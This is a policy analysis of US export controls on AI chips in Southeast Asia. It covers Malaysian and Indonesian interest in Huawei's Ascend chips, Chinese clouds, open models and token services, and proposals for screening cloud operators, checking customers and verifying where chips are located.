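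The host governments have some leverage. They can enter a data centre, demand its records and prosecute a dealer who lied, while BIS has few officers in the region and usually needs local permission to inspect anything. Malaysia's proposed monitoring law would therefore be valuable to Washington, and Malaysia could reasonably ask for faster licences in return.

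## Whether the region would turn to Huawei chips and Chinese clouds

Companies in Southeast Asia already use Chinese AI models and cloud services, mainly because they are cheap. Huawei's AI chips are much less widely used there, despite two rounds of interest in Malaysia. US licences affect chips, clouds and models differently, which complicates the backfire argument that they will push the region further towards China. The licences even hold back Chinese clouds, which rely partly on Nvidia chips.

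### The argument that controls help China

In February 2025, Microsoft objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The rule put Singapore, Indonesia and many other friendly countries in a second tier and capped the AI data-centre capacity that American companies could build there. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* stresses that customers who build their systems on an American cloud need confidence that they can buy more capacity later. If a cap puts that in doubt, they look for another supplier, which Microsoft thought would obviously be Chinese. It predicted a repeat of China's rise in 5G telecoms equipment a decade earlier.

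The company had a commercial interest, since it runs data centres in many second-tier countries, but it still wanted to keep the rule's security standards and checks against diversion. It also wanted the Commerce Department to have enough resources to approve applications faster.

The November 2026 rule exempts American companies from the destination licence, so an Indonesian bank that worries about future capacity can still rent from Microsoft. Local operators such as YTL and Indosat still face that uncertainty, as do governments that want a locally owned national system.

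NVIDIA objected to the Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule would weaken America's competitiveness and restrict technology already common in gaming PCs. He did not say that buyers would turn to Huawei, but David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, did make that argument about restrictions on friendly countries. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites milder reasons for dropping the rule, namely the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries. Eighteen months later, the same administration imposed a licence requirement on Singapore and Indonesia.

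*China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, a Hudson Institute paper by Lee that Google sponsored, explains why governments in the region might react as Microsoft feared. Most of them think it too risky to side firmly with the US or China, because they might choose the loser and would give up what the other could offer. So they hedge by taking what they can from both and avoiding decisions they cannot reverse. Lee writes that they hedge against American demands as well as Chinese ones. A government that thinks this way has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier, even one with worse chips, because Washington can refuse it a licence.

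Lee Chee Leong, who teaches international relations at the University of Malaya, told the business magazine The Wire China that Malaysia's government wants two AI ecosystems, one led by the US and one by China, each running from semiconductors to infrastructure. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told the South China Morning Post in November 2026 that Malaysia leaned towards neither the US nor China, though he found it easier to coordinate with China.

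The strongest version of the backfire argument is that Huawei could win customers even with chips weaker than Nvidia's. A Malaysian operator facing a wait of months for a US licence might buy from Huawei instead, which would offer a loan and engineers to install the chips. The operator's staff would then learn Huawei's software, making a second order easier. The US would lose the first sale and the power to attach conditions to the next one.

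### Whether Huawei has chips to spare

Defenders of the controls reply that Huawei has almost no AI chips to export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Huawei struggled to supply customers for much of 2025 and planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 430,000, which would be more than a quarter below that target.

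To replace the 680,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies may rent in Southeast Asia, at 0.77 of an H100 per chip, Huawei would need:

680,000 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 883,000 chips

That is about two years' output of Huawei's 910C. But the tenants who rent this compute are Chinese. If they leave, the hubs will no longer need chips to serve them, and the host countries' own banks, ministries and universities need far fewer.

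Indonesia gives an idea of the difference. 富 (2026), in *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?*, an article for the Chinese state outlet China Economic Net, cites a government count of 274 megawatts in Indonesian data centres in late 2025. The industry association thinks about 30% of the country's capacity can support AI. The Huawei-equipped campus in Inner Mongolia needs 1.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, so filling all of Indonesia's AI-ready space with 910Cs would take:

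274 MW × 0.30 ≈ 82 MW

82,000 kW ÷ 1.8 kW ≈ 45,600 H100-equivalents

45,600 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 59,000 chips

Huawei could supply that with about 14% of a year's 910C output, if Beijing were willing to let Chinese developers go without those chips. The shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt that Huawei will soon take over the regional market, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will win a few prominent government contracts.

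The shortage may also ease. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a Chinese AI conference, mentions congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip that matches the H200 in 2028. Supporters of the controls take this as a sign that the policy is delaying China. Critics answer that Chinese workarounds become permanent once they succeed, while Washington can always revise its controls. If the critics are right, operators' adoption of Huawei's software in 2027 could matter more than the small number of chips they buy that year.

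### Malaysia's first Huawei plan

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". She promised 3,000 units by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Her office withdrew the statement a day later. It gave no explanation, and the trade ministry then denied that the government had any part in the project, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025). A Huawei representative also denied the sale.

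A private project did exist. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relays reports that a local company, Skyvast Cloud, ran its system on servers with eight Ascend chips each. Skyvast and Leadyo, a Chinese chip-testing firm, planned to deploy 3,000 chips by 2026. If these were Teo's 3,000 units and all were 910Cs, they would fill 375 servers and supply at most about 2,300 H100-equivalents. That is a third of one percent of the compute that Chinese companies may rent in the region. It is unclear how many of the chips Skyvast has installed.

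Six days before Teo's speech, BIS had given Malaysia a reason to back away by warning companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend chips. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on a rule that forbids dealing in goods that one knows are connected to a breach of US export law. BIS thinks the rule probably covers Ascend chips because Huawei and its manufacturers are likely to have broken US controls in developing or producing them. A Malaysian buyer that has never dealt with an American company could therefore face penalties for using the chips.

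The law firm Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes the guidance as effectively banning American and foreign companies from using, selling, transferring, financing or servicing Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips. The usual exceptions to US licence requirements do not apply, so a user would need a separate waiver. BIS itself has been less definite, first announcing that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US rules, then changing this to a warning about "risks".

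The May 2025 plan may be the best early example of a country turning to Huawei because it expected US restrictions. Until 13 May, the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement was due to apply to Malaysia from 15 May, and Skyvast's partners presumably made their plans before that changed. But no one involved cited the rule as a reason, and Malaysia dropped the plan under American pressure.

### Malaysia's second look at Huawei

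In September 2026 Malaysia was again considering Huawei, this time for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) national AI system. The government was leaning towards Huawei, according to the Bloomberg report *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). It had signed nothing, and the chip it was considering, the 910C, was one of those the US warning covered (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). No foreign government had yet openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones or publicly refused to follow the warning.

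Bloomberg could not establish how many chips Malaysia might buy, but the budget sets a rough ceiling. If a 910C cost $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT, and Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips:

494,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 24,700 chips

These chips would supply about 19,000 H100-equivalents and take up 6% of Huawei's 910C output in 2026. At half the price, Malaysia could buy 49,400 chips, or 11% of that output. Huawei could probably fill the real order, which would be smaller because the money also has to pay for buildings, networks and staff.

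According to *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push* (Kannan, 2026), the government wanted a national system mainly to keep official, military and intelligence data in Malaysia. Anwar had complained about the US Cloud Act, which lets American courts order US technology companies to hand over data they store abroad. SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips* quotes him calling the law unreasonable and asking, "how does one argue with President Trump?"

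The Cloud Act is a reason to avoid American cloud companies, but it hardly explains a preference for Huawei's chips. Using Nvidia's chips to process Malaysia's data would not put that data in Nvidia's hands. Telekom Malaysia, the state-linked operator that won the tender to run the system, could keep the data under Malaysian control with either company's hardware. It already uses Huawei equipment in its cloud and Nvidia chips in its AI service.

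Price better explains the choice of Huawei. Semafor's *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips despite US warnings* (2026) points to Huawei's steep discounts while a worldwide memory shortage has made computing expensive. The government regarded the decision as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with its discussions cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the Bloomberg report.

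In September 2026 an ordinary Malaysian buyer did not need a licence for Nvidia's chips, so a refused licence cannot be the explanation. The government may still have feared that Washington would cut off supplies later, but it had not ruled out American chips. Kannan reports that it was considering another tender in which Nvidia and its American rival AMD could compete, and that officials from Malaysia's National Security Council planned to visit Washington that month.

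Huawei is also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and Сизов writes that the Trump administration has been working on a counter-offer. Kannan says that the United States is preparing packages of hardware and finance for developing countries. Such offers could win contracts that cannot be won by warning buyers about Ascend chips. They are less convincing in Malaysia, where the destination licence means a locally owned operator cannot be sure the American chips will arrive.

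### Chinese clouds that depend on American chips

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent already have a large presence in Southeast Asia. Cloud companies group their data centres into availability zones, each with one or more data centres and its own power and network connections. According to The Wire China, the three Chinese companies report 37 zones in the region, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft report 30. These counts do not measure capacity, because zones vary in size and not all the Chinese ones can run AI.

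Chinese cloud companies are still expanding in Southeast Asia. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes growth in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Tanner's *Tencent Cloud gearing up to launch first cloud region in Malaysia* covers Tencent's plans there. Low prices attract customers. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up that builds virtual worlds, told The Wire China that using Alibaba's servers had cut its costs by 70% to 80%. Local partners also help the Chinese companies expand. Lee describes how the Indonesian company Indonet resells Alibaba's cloud services and builds them into its own products, so Indonet's growth now depends on Alibaba.

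Most of these customers may not need AI chips. Paratekno, a partner of Huawei's cloud business in Indonesia, has signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten have shown interest in AI models. Storing files and running a company's database take ordinary processors, which the November 2026 rule does not cover. Chinese clouds can therefore keep gaining such business whatever BIS does with its licences.

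Alibaba reportedly uses Nvidia chips for AI in Johor (Tan, The Business Times), and Tencent has arranged to use some in Indonesia. The two companies may use these chips mainly for their own models, leaving few for local customers. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and presumably relies on its own Ascend chips, but there is no public count of how many are in its Southeast Asian centres.

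The rule therefore hurts Chinese clouds too. Suppose a hospital in Penang wants to run a large model and can rent from either Alibaba or Amazon. If Alibaba gets its chips from a Malaysian operator and uses more than 12 million TPP in the data centre, the operator probably needs a licence under § 744.24, because its immediate customer is headquartered in China, even though the final user is Malaysian. Amazon can bring in new B300s for the same hospital without a destination licence.

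To take many AI customers from Amazon, Alibaba would need licences, Chinese chips in the region, or a way to serve customers from China. Malaysia seems unlikely to object to Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar accepted the rule for American companies on 1 December but rejected limits on investors from other countries. Alibaba would still have to find enough of Huawei's Ascend chips and accept the risk of US penalties.

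### Chinese models

Chinese companies have had more success with models, and chip licences have little to do with it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish the weights of many of their models, so a developer in Singapore can download and adapt one for free, then run it on Nvidia chips. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a Jakarta think tank, told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Anthropic's Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one".

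DeepSeek V4 also attracts users because of its size, with 1.6 trillion parameters compared with 31 billion for Google's open model Gemma 4. A specialist at the Malaysian consultancy Entermind AI said his firm wanted the biggest model and that no Western company offered an open one of that size. OpenAI and Anthropic have powerful models, but customers cannot download them. American companies could compete for these users by publishing the weights of larger models, without any change in export controls.

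Evidence of how widely people use Chinese models is patchy:

| Place | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Chinese start-up Z.ai earned more there in the first half of 2025 than in any other region outside China | Paying demand exists |
| Singapore | A start-up founder estimates that half of AI developers test both Chinese and Western models and half use only Western ones | Developers add Chinese models to Western ones |
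| Indonesia | A researcher who worked with students at ten universities found none using Qwen or DeepSeek daily | ChatGPT dominates simple everyday use |
| Worldwide | American models' share of downloads from Hugging Face fell from 60% to 16% in four years | Developers have moved away from American open models |

All four come from The Wire China. The download figures are the most dramatic, but they are weak evidence about the region, and they leave out ChatGPT and Claude, whose models can't be downloaded. The Singapore and Indonesia figures are each one person's impression. An employee of a large Chinese technology company was gloomy about Indonesia, and used the phrase "dropping an ice cube in a hotpot" to describe his firm's AI efforts there.

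Developers can use Chinese models without using Chinese hardware. YTL's AI division trained its own models, called Ilmu, on Nvidia's GB200 chips and learned from research published by Chinese laboratories. The government-backed programme AI Singapore has adapted models from Alibaba, Google and Meta for the region's languages.

Downloaded weights also give Beijing less leverage than a cloud contract, because they keep working if the supplier withdraws. But they can still reflect Chinese political positions. NurAI, a Malaysian Islamic chatbot that its makers present as a collaboration with DeepSeek, echoes the Chinese government's justifications when asked about China's treatment of the Uyghurs. The region could also become more dependent on Chinese suppliers if more of them stop publishing weights, as Alibaba has done with its latest Qwen models.

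### Token factories

A Chinese company can also keep both the chips and the model in China and sell only the answers. Providers usually charge by the token, so Chinese companies call the data centres that produce these answers "token factories". A customer in Jakarta can send a question to a model in China and get the answer back without having to import chips, build a data centre or hire staff to maintain a cluster.

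Runjian, a company from the southern region of Guangxi, launched one in July 2026. 富 reports that the company signed agreements with Indonesian and Malaysian partners, including Malaysia's National Aerospace and Defence Industries. Its site in Nanning uses local renewable power and a dedicated line to Southeast Asia. *Tokens are China's next goldmine*, an article on the promotional website Invest in China, says that in April users in parts of Southeast Asia began calling AI services in Shantou, a port city further east.

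These services avoid two of the obstacles to Huawei's exports. The customer does not need a US licence and does not install an Ascend chip, though on a strict legal reading, paying for answers from one might count as using it. Huawei's chips are also better suited to answering requests than to training. But the services still run on chips that Chinese developers could have used, so if token exports grew large, they would add to the shortage in China.

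There is little sign yet that the region has turned to Chinese token factories, which use chips in China to serve customers abroad. Weijin Research, in *Chinese Token Export*, considers them a long-term plan rather than a trade companies can already expand at will, though it accepts that they can work for some small inference jobs. Runjian has announced partners, but 富's article gives no sales figures. Many governments also want data to stay in their own countries. Runjian says it can install systems on a customer's premises and is working on encryption that would let it process requests without being able to read them. An on-site system, however, would need chips in the customer's country, which token factories are supposed to make unnecessary.

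One source links demand for such services to US export restrictions, citing an Asia Times report that the wait for advanced chips in Vietnam had grown from 8 weeks to 26. The restrictions may have contributed, but the recent wait for new B300s has been 26 to 40 weeks, so Vietnamese buyers may be waiting no longer than many others.

### The cost of switching

A developer can replace one model with another fairly easily by changing the address its program sends requests to, adjusting its instructions and testing the results. Alteredverse uses Claude to write software and Qwen to generate characters for its virtual worlds. Changing clouds takes longer because the customer has to move its data and rebuild whatever depends on the old provider's services.

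Changing chips is harder still, because many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for controlling its chips, and Huawei's chips use a different system, CANN. A company that only wants to run a popular model may find a version that already works on Huawei's Ascend chips. One with its own programs has to adapt them and find out why some run slowly. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascends. Skilled staff are scarce in much of the region, though Huawei is trying to change that by teaching its technology to students at Indonesia's Bandung Institute of Technology, as Lee describes.

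Hardware costs also favour Nvidia unless Huawei offers a large discount. Suppose an operator wants 10,000 H100-equivalents for five years, with electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The table assumes that a 910C costs $20,000 and uses the power needs of the Johor and Inner Mongolia campuses:

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4,000 | 13,000 |
| Price of the chips | $160 million | $260 million |
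| Power | 8 MW | 18 MW |
| Electricity over five years | $35 million | $79 million |
| Total | $195 million | $339 million |

To match Nvidia's total, Huawei would have to charge:

(195 − 79) million ÷ 13,000 ≈ $8,900 a chip

That is a discount of about 55%, before the operator pays for any software changes. The gap would be smaller for a customer that mainly answers users' requests, because memory speed then matters more than arithmetic speed.

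Waiting for a licence can change this comparison. At the late-November rent of $7.19 an hour, 4,000 B300s would earn up to $20.7 million a month. A 38-day wait, the average for BIS applications in 2023, would cost the operator about $26 million in rent. If the operator never recovered the lost rent, a seven-month wait would cancel Nvidia's $144 million advantage. In practice the operator would earn some of the money later, and tenants would probably pay less to rent Huawei's chips. Even so, Washington could help keep Huawei out by deciding applications quickly, and Huawei could not easily offset that with a modest discount.

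Fear of US penalties discourages buyers from choosing Chinese technology, and discounts don't remove that risk. If Washington punished Telekom Malaysia for using Huawei's Ascend chips, the company could lose its supply of Nvidia chips, and a bank that financed the Ascend purchase could face penalties too. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, told The Wire China that a Malaysian agreement with Alibaba and Huawei would attract unfavourable American attention. Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but no Chinese companies, as its main partners for AI infrastructure and training.

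The US warning about Huawei's Ascend chips has so far helped to keep Huawei out, but it deters buyers only while they expect to get Nvidia chips. If BIS refused Telekom Malaysia's applications for Nvidia chips, a threat to withhold them would have little effect on the company. Refusing many licences could therefore weaken the warning.

### What would count as backfire

Chinese technology would have spread in Southeast Asia even without US controls. Chinese companies offer cheap loans and, as Lee describes, combine AI with investment in power grids, data centres and training. The Guangxi government put 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into an AI centre near Kuala Lumpur in 2025. Adoption counts as backfire only if it exceeds what price, finance and open models would have produced anyway.

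The clearest evidence that the controls were pushing buyers toward Chinese suppliers would be an operator that ordered Nvidia chips, was refused a licence or faced a long delay, and installed Huawei's Ascend chips instead. A customer that left a local neocloud for Huawei's cloud because the neocloud could not expand would also count, as would a ministry that dropped a planned Nvidia system and bought tokens from data centres in Nanning, China. More downloads of Qwen would not count, since Qwen also runs on Nvidia chips, and neither would a memorandum with Huawei that leads to no purchase.

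The known cases do not meet this test:

| Case | Did a US licence stand in the way? | Did Chinese technology replace American? |
|---|---|---|
| Skyvast's Ascend plan, May 2025 | BIS had just dropped a planned requirement | Unclear; the government disowned the plan |
| Malaysia's national AI system, September 2026 | No | Malaysia had signed nothing at the time |
| Runjian's token agreements, July 2026 | No | No sales figures |
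| Nvidia's reported shipping pause, November 2026 | Probably, for some orders | No reported switch to Ascends |

The absence of a clear case means little so soon after the rule took effect. BIS has barely had time to refuse anyone, and a buyer that gave up on Nvidia would need months to negotiate with Huawei and install the chips. Evidence from the second half of 2027 would be more informative.

A comparison with countries outside the destination licence would help by then:

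effect of the licence = growth of Chinese AI hardware in the hub states − growth in comparable countries

If Ascend's share of new AI chips rose by 10 percentage points in the hub states and by 7 in comparable countries, the licence might explain 3 points, and cheaper chips or better Chinese software could explain the rest. Comparable countries are hard to find. Vietnam and the Philippines are nearby and not on the list, but Lee notes that both see China as a military threat and distrust its technology more than Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia do. That distrust would account for part of any difference in how much Ascend's share rose.

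Malaysia's national AI system could be an earlier test. If Washington promptly licenses Nvidia chips for Telekom Malaysia and the government still chooses Huawei, the licence requirement is probably not the main reason. If the application stalls and Huawei then wins the contract, the critics will have a strong case, even though the order would be small.

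## Screening cloud operators and their customers

The licence requirement depends on the destination country, so a careful Malaysian operator and a smuggler's front company both need a licence for their next Nvidia chips. Under operator screening, BIS would approve particular operators and let them import chips as long as they checked who used the chips. Screening works fairly well on Chinese companies that rent under their own names, as ByteDance and Tencent reportedly do, but badly on tenants who hide behind a convincing intermediary. An operator can also measure how much compute a tenant uses far more reliably than it can establish what the compute is for. American officials and legislators have drafted several versions of screening since 2024, and the November 2026 rule already contains parts of them.

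### The procedure

A full screening system has seven steps:

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the operator | Chinese owners, weak security, past violations | An operator that becomes careless after approval |
| Identify the tenant and its ultimate owner | A Chinese parent in a company register | A front company with no corporate tie to the real user |
| Record the purpose and amount of compute | A tiny firm that orders thousands of chips | A false purpose that sounds reasonable |
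| Watch for changes | A new owner, or a sudden jump in use | Slow growth, or growth spread over several operators |
| Report to a regulator | One customer that rents from many operators | Whatever the operator leaves out |
| Audit | Missing chips and false records | Users whom the auditor has no time to trace |
| Suspend access | Further use by a tenant that broke the terms | Models that the tenant has already downloaded |

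Most of the daily work is in the second step. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters to investigate the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. For a tenant in Kuala Lumpur, that means tracing its ownership up through each shareholder to a person, a government or a listed company. The operator can compare the result with the tenant's bank, its staff and the places its engineers log in from. Tan points out that anonymous shell companies can hide the owner and virtual private networks can hide the user's location.

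The Kimi K3 dispute suggests that resellers need their own rule. An operator could refuse to serve resellers unless they name every customer above a certain size and agree to do the same for their customers' customers.

Only a regulator can add up a tenant's use across operators. Suppose a developer rents 800 B300s, equivalent to 2,000 H100s, from each of 25 operators. Each operator sees a medium-sized customer, but together they supply the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. To detect this, the regulator needs reports that identify the tenant's ultimate owner consistently, for example by a company registration number.

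### Telling training from other work

An operator knows a lot about a job without opening the tenant's files. It knows how many chips it assigned and how long they have run, and it can measure their power use and network traffic. Traffic leaving the data centre helps distinguish pre-training from a chatbot service, because pre-training sends out little except occasional copies of the weights, while a chatbot service sends out a constant stream of short replies.

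These signs can justify asking what a tenant is running, but they are often too weak to settle it, especially when the tenant trains recommender systems or mixes training with inference. A tenant could also generate pointless traffic to disguise a job, though this would slow the job somewhat. Nvidia's chips since the H100 can keep a tenant's data encrypted even from the operator, which protects honest customers but also prevents the operator from quickly inspecting the program.

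The operator can still calculate the largest training run that a tenant could have completed:

largest possible run = number of chips × peak speed × time

For 757 H100s, the most that an operator may supply to Chinese companies without a licence, over 30 days at 16 bits:

757 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2% of a training run of 10^26 operations, even if every chip worked at its theoretical peak. The operator can therefore rule out a large run without knowing anything about the job. It can't rule out fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with much less compute. A compute limit is suited to concerns about frontier models, but a military laboratory adapting an open model needs few chips, and only a check on the customer's identity can stop it.

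For large jobs, an operator could ask the customer to explain the work, and to let an independent auditor inspect the program if the explanation doesn't fit the measurements. Tan suggests a similar audit when a customer passes a set amount of compute. He notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical means to do so.

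### Approving operators in advance

At the end of September 2024, BIS announced an approval programme for data centres. An approved operator, or "validated end user", could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required an operator's application to list its current and potential customers, disclose dealings with blacklisted organisations, and explain how much compute each use needed. The operator also had to describe its guards, its staff's access to the machines, its network and how it managed tenants' accounts. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed the application. The host country's government also had to give Washington assurances about the safe use of the chips, so an operator with perfect records could fail if its government declined to take part.

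Approval came with conditions, which could include inspections by US officials and a cap on the compute supplied to countries of concern. Every six months, the operator had to report its chip stock, its customers and how each customer used the compute. BIS could suspend or revoke the approval.

Half-yearly reports are too slow to let BIS stop the largest tenants' training runs. The report covering January to June was due on 15 July. A developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents could start a run of 10^26 operations on 1 January, finish it around the start of March and download the weights more than four months before BIS learned of it. For BIS to have a chance of stopping very large jobs, operators would have to report them before they start or within days.

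The programme was also small. BIS expected ten applications, whereas Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. It covered only countries where advanced chips needed a licence, which did not then include the hub states. The destination licence has since added them to that group, so the 2024 text would suit them much better today.

An approved operator would still not be free to serve whichever Chinese tenants it chose, because approval would have replaced the destination licence but not the licence requirement for remote access. The 2024 text forbids using the chips for activities listed in part 744 of the export regulations, and BIS has since put the remote-access control in that part.

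The programme's current status is uncertain. BIS revised it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, still listed detailed conditions for operators. Among other conditions, operators needed a credible plan or record on security and human rights, and could have no ties to military or military-intelligence users, even through a parent company or staff. The November rule then removed most of the Diffusion Rule, so an operator would need to confirm with BIS before relying on any version of the programme.

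### Checking the customers of cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a different kind of screening, modelled on banks' customer checks. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, make foreign resellers of their services do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have covered Oracle's service to ByteDance more readily than a Malaysian company's rental of its own chips.

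The Biden administration left office without finishing the proposal. President Trump then revoked the executive order that called for the reports on AI training, though an earlier order on identifying cloud customers remained in force. Tan wrote in May 2026 that Washington had taken few steps to restrict rented compute, which suggests that the proposal was still unfinished.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a firmer basis for such checks by counting remote access as an export. BIS could then require cloud companies in the United States and abroad to verify their users, with civil and criminal penalties for companies that don't. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, calls cloud rental the "weakest link" in the controls.

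If the bill became law, BIS would still have to write regulations before any screening under it could begin. The House passed a 2024 version, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version, H.R. 2683, in January 2026, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. Lawmakers could also include it in the annual defence bill.

The bill's main advantage over the November rule is that it covers data centres inside the United States, which the rule seems to leave out. Tan argues that blocking access only to foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in America. Screening both would remove that incentive, but it would also let Washington allow supervised renting in the United States while restricting it abroad.

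### Conditions on H200s sold to China

The licence terms for H200s contain some of the most detailed customer checks BIS has put into force, and they apply to chips going to China itself. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's customer checks and the physical security at the site. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also list the intended remote users that are located, or have a parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. Military users and blacklisted companies may not have remote access.

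For most of 2026, a cloud company in Shanghai had to disclose its Chinese tenants to get H200s under licence, while a Malaysian operator could rent more powerful chips to the same tenants without telling BIS.

A buyer that rents out its chips must also promise that neither it nor its tenants will transfer model weights trained on those chips to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this condition would stop a tenant from publishing an open model, since anyone can download published weights. It is unclear whether BIS intends this. It would be hard to prove which chips produced a particular set of weights, especially if the developer used several clusters.

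The weakness of the H200 terms is that the exporter vouches for a buyer it cannot easily inspect. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but its officers are less free to enter a data centre in Shanghai than one in Johor. The same checks would probably be more useful in Malaysia, where the government cooperates.

### Locating the chips

Location verification tests whether a chip is where its buyer says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The time that the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so:

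maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply after two milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres, a range that includes Johor. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, unless someone has copied the chip's key. Chips that stop responding may be broken or disconnected, so an inspector has to find out which.

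The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software for this purpose. Such checks could have shown early on whether chips were missing from Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia. They would have shown nothing wrong in Jakarta, where the chips INF Tech rented stayed in the right building throughout. Location verification therefore makes audits cheaper and helps against diversion, but it must be combined with customer checks to deal with renting.

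### Screening in the November 2026 rule

The November rule already covers several of the seven steps. Operators have to check who owns their tenants, measure the compute they supply to Chinese companies and watch for later changes. BIS also warns that it may temporarily bar exports to foreign companies involved in evasion, which would work much like suspending an operator's approval.

BIS decides licence applications case by case, so it could add more conditions without writing another rule. A licence for a Johor data centre could require monthly reports on large tenants, outside audits and separate machines for recommendation systems. If BIS applied the same conditions to every operator, the individual licences would together amount to a screening programme.

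The rule's summary describes no way for a Malaysian company with good checks to earn the exemption that American companies have. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a bargain in which data centres carry out due diligence in exchange for controlled technology. A local operator in the hub states now has to do the due diligence and still wait for the chips. BIS could fix this by extending the exemption to approved operators of any nationality, except those with a Chinese parent.

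### Permitting supervised renting

Operators that screen their customers need a policy for the Chinese tenants they find. They can turn away those above a threshold or let them stay under supervision. One argument for letting them stay is that the operator keeps control of rented chips. It can end a job on a B300 in Johor the same day, whereas Washington can't switch off an H200 that a Chinese company owns in Shanghai.

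Tan sees revenue, visibility and leverage as advantages of leaving rentals alone, but supervised renting would have them too. He adds that Washington can cut off access only once, so it may want to wait until Chinese AI becomes more dangerous.

How much the US government can learn about a data centre's tenants depends on who operates it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. With an independent Malaysian operator, Washington would learn about tenants mainly from the reports the operator agreed to send. If Chinese companies rent in third countries partly to avoid American intelligence, supervision could drive away the tenants Washington most wants to observe and leave it with detailed reports on harmless ones.

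The main objection is that withdrawing access does not take back a model that has already been trained. Its owner can copy the weights to China, publish them, or use the model's answers to train another. Stopping a run partway also achieves less than it seems to, because developers save copies of the weights as they go. A tenant whose access ends on day 40 of a 60-day run can resume from the last copy if it finds other chips.

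Defenders of supervised renting can reply that models age quickly. A Chinese laboratory that loses its chips keeps this year's model but struggles to train next year's, which may matter more in a long competition. This argument works for commercial rivalry but not for specific dangerous abilities, such as designing a weapon or breaking into power grids, because a model that has such an ability keeps it after better models appear. To keep a laboratory from training such a model, BIS would have to block the training run before it began.

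Supervision also does not serve every purpose of the controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, expects the November rule to help protect America's lead in AI, but a supervised tenant can erode that lead while obeying every condition. Supervised renting makes most sense if rentals are capped well below the size of a frontier cluster. Washington would then keep some visibility and leverage without supplying the largest training runs.

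### Costs, privacy, sovereignty and incentives

Tan expects cloud providers to carry most of the burden of checking users, which would raise their costs and might make Chinese chips more attractive. The burden depends heavily on an operator's size. If staff, record-keeping and an outside auditor cost $1.3 million a year (an invented figure), an operator with 4,000 B300s would spend about 0.5% of its revenue on screening, since it earns up to $252 million a year at the late-November rent of $7.19 per chip per hour. One with 200 chips earns up to $12.6 million and would spend about 10%. Small operators could share an auditor, or face only the basic identity check while they have too few chips to matter.

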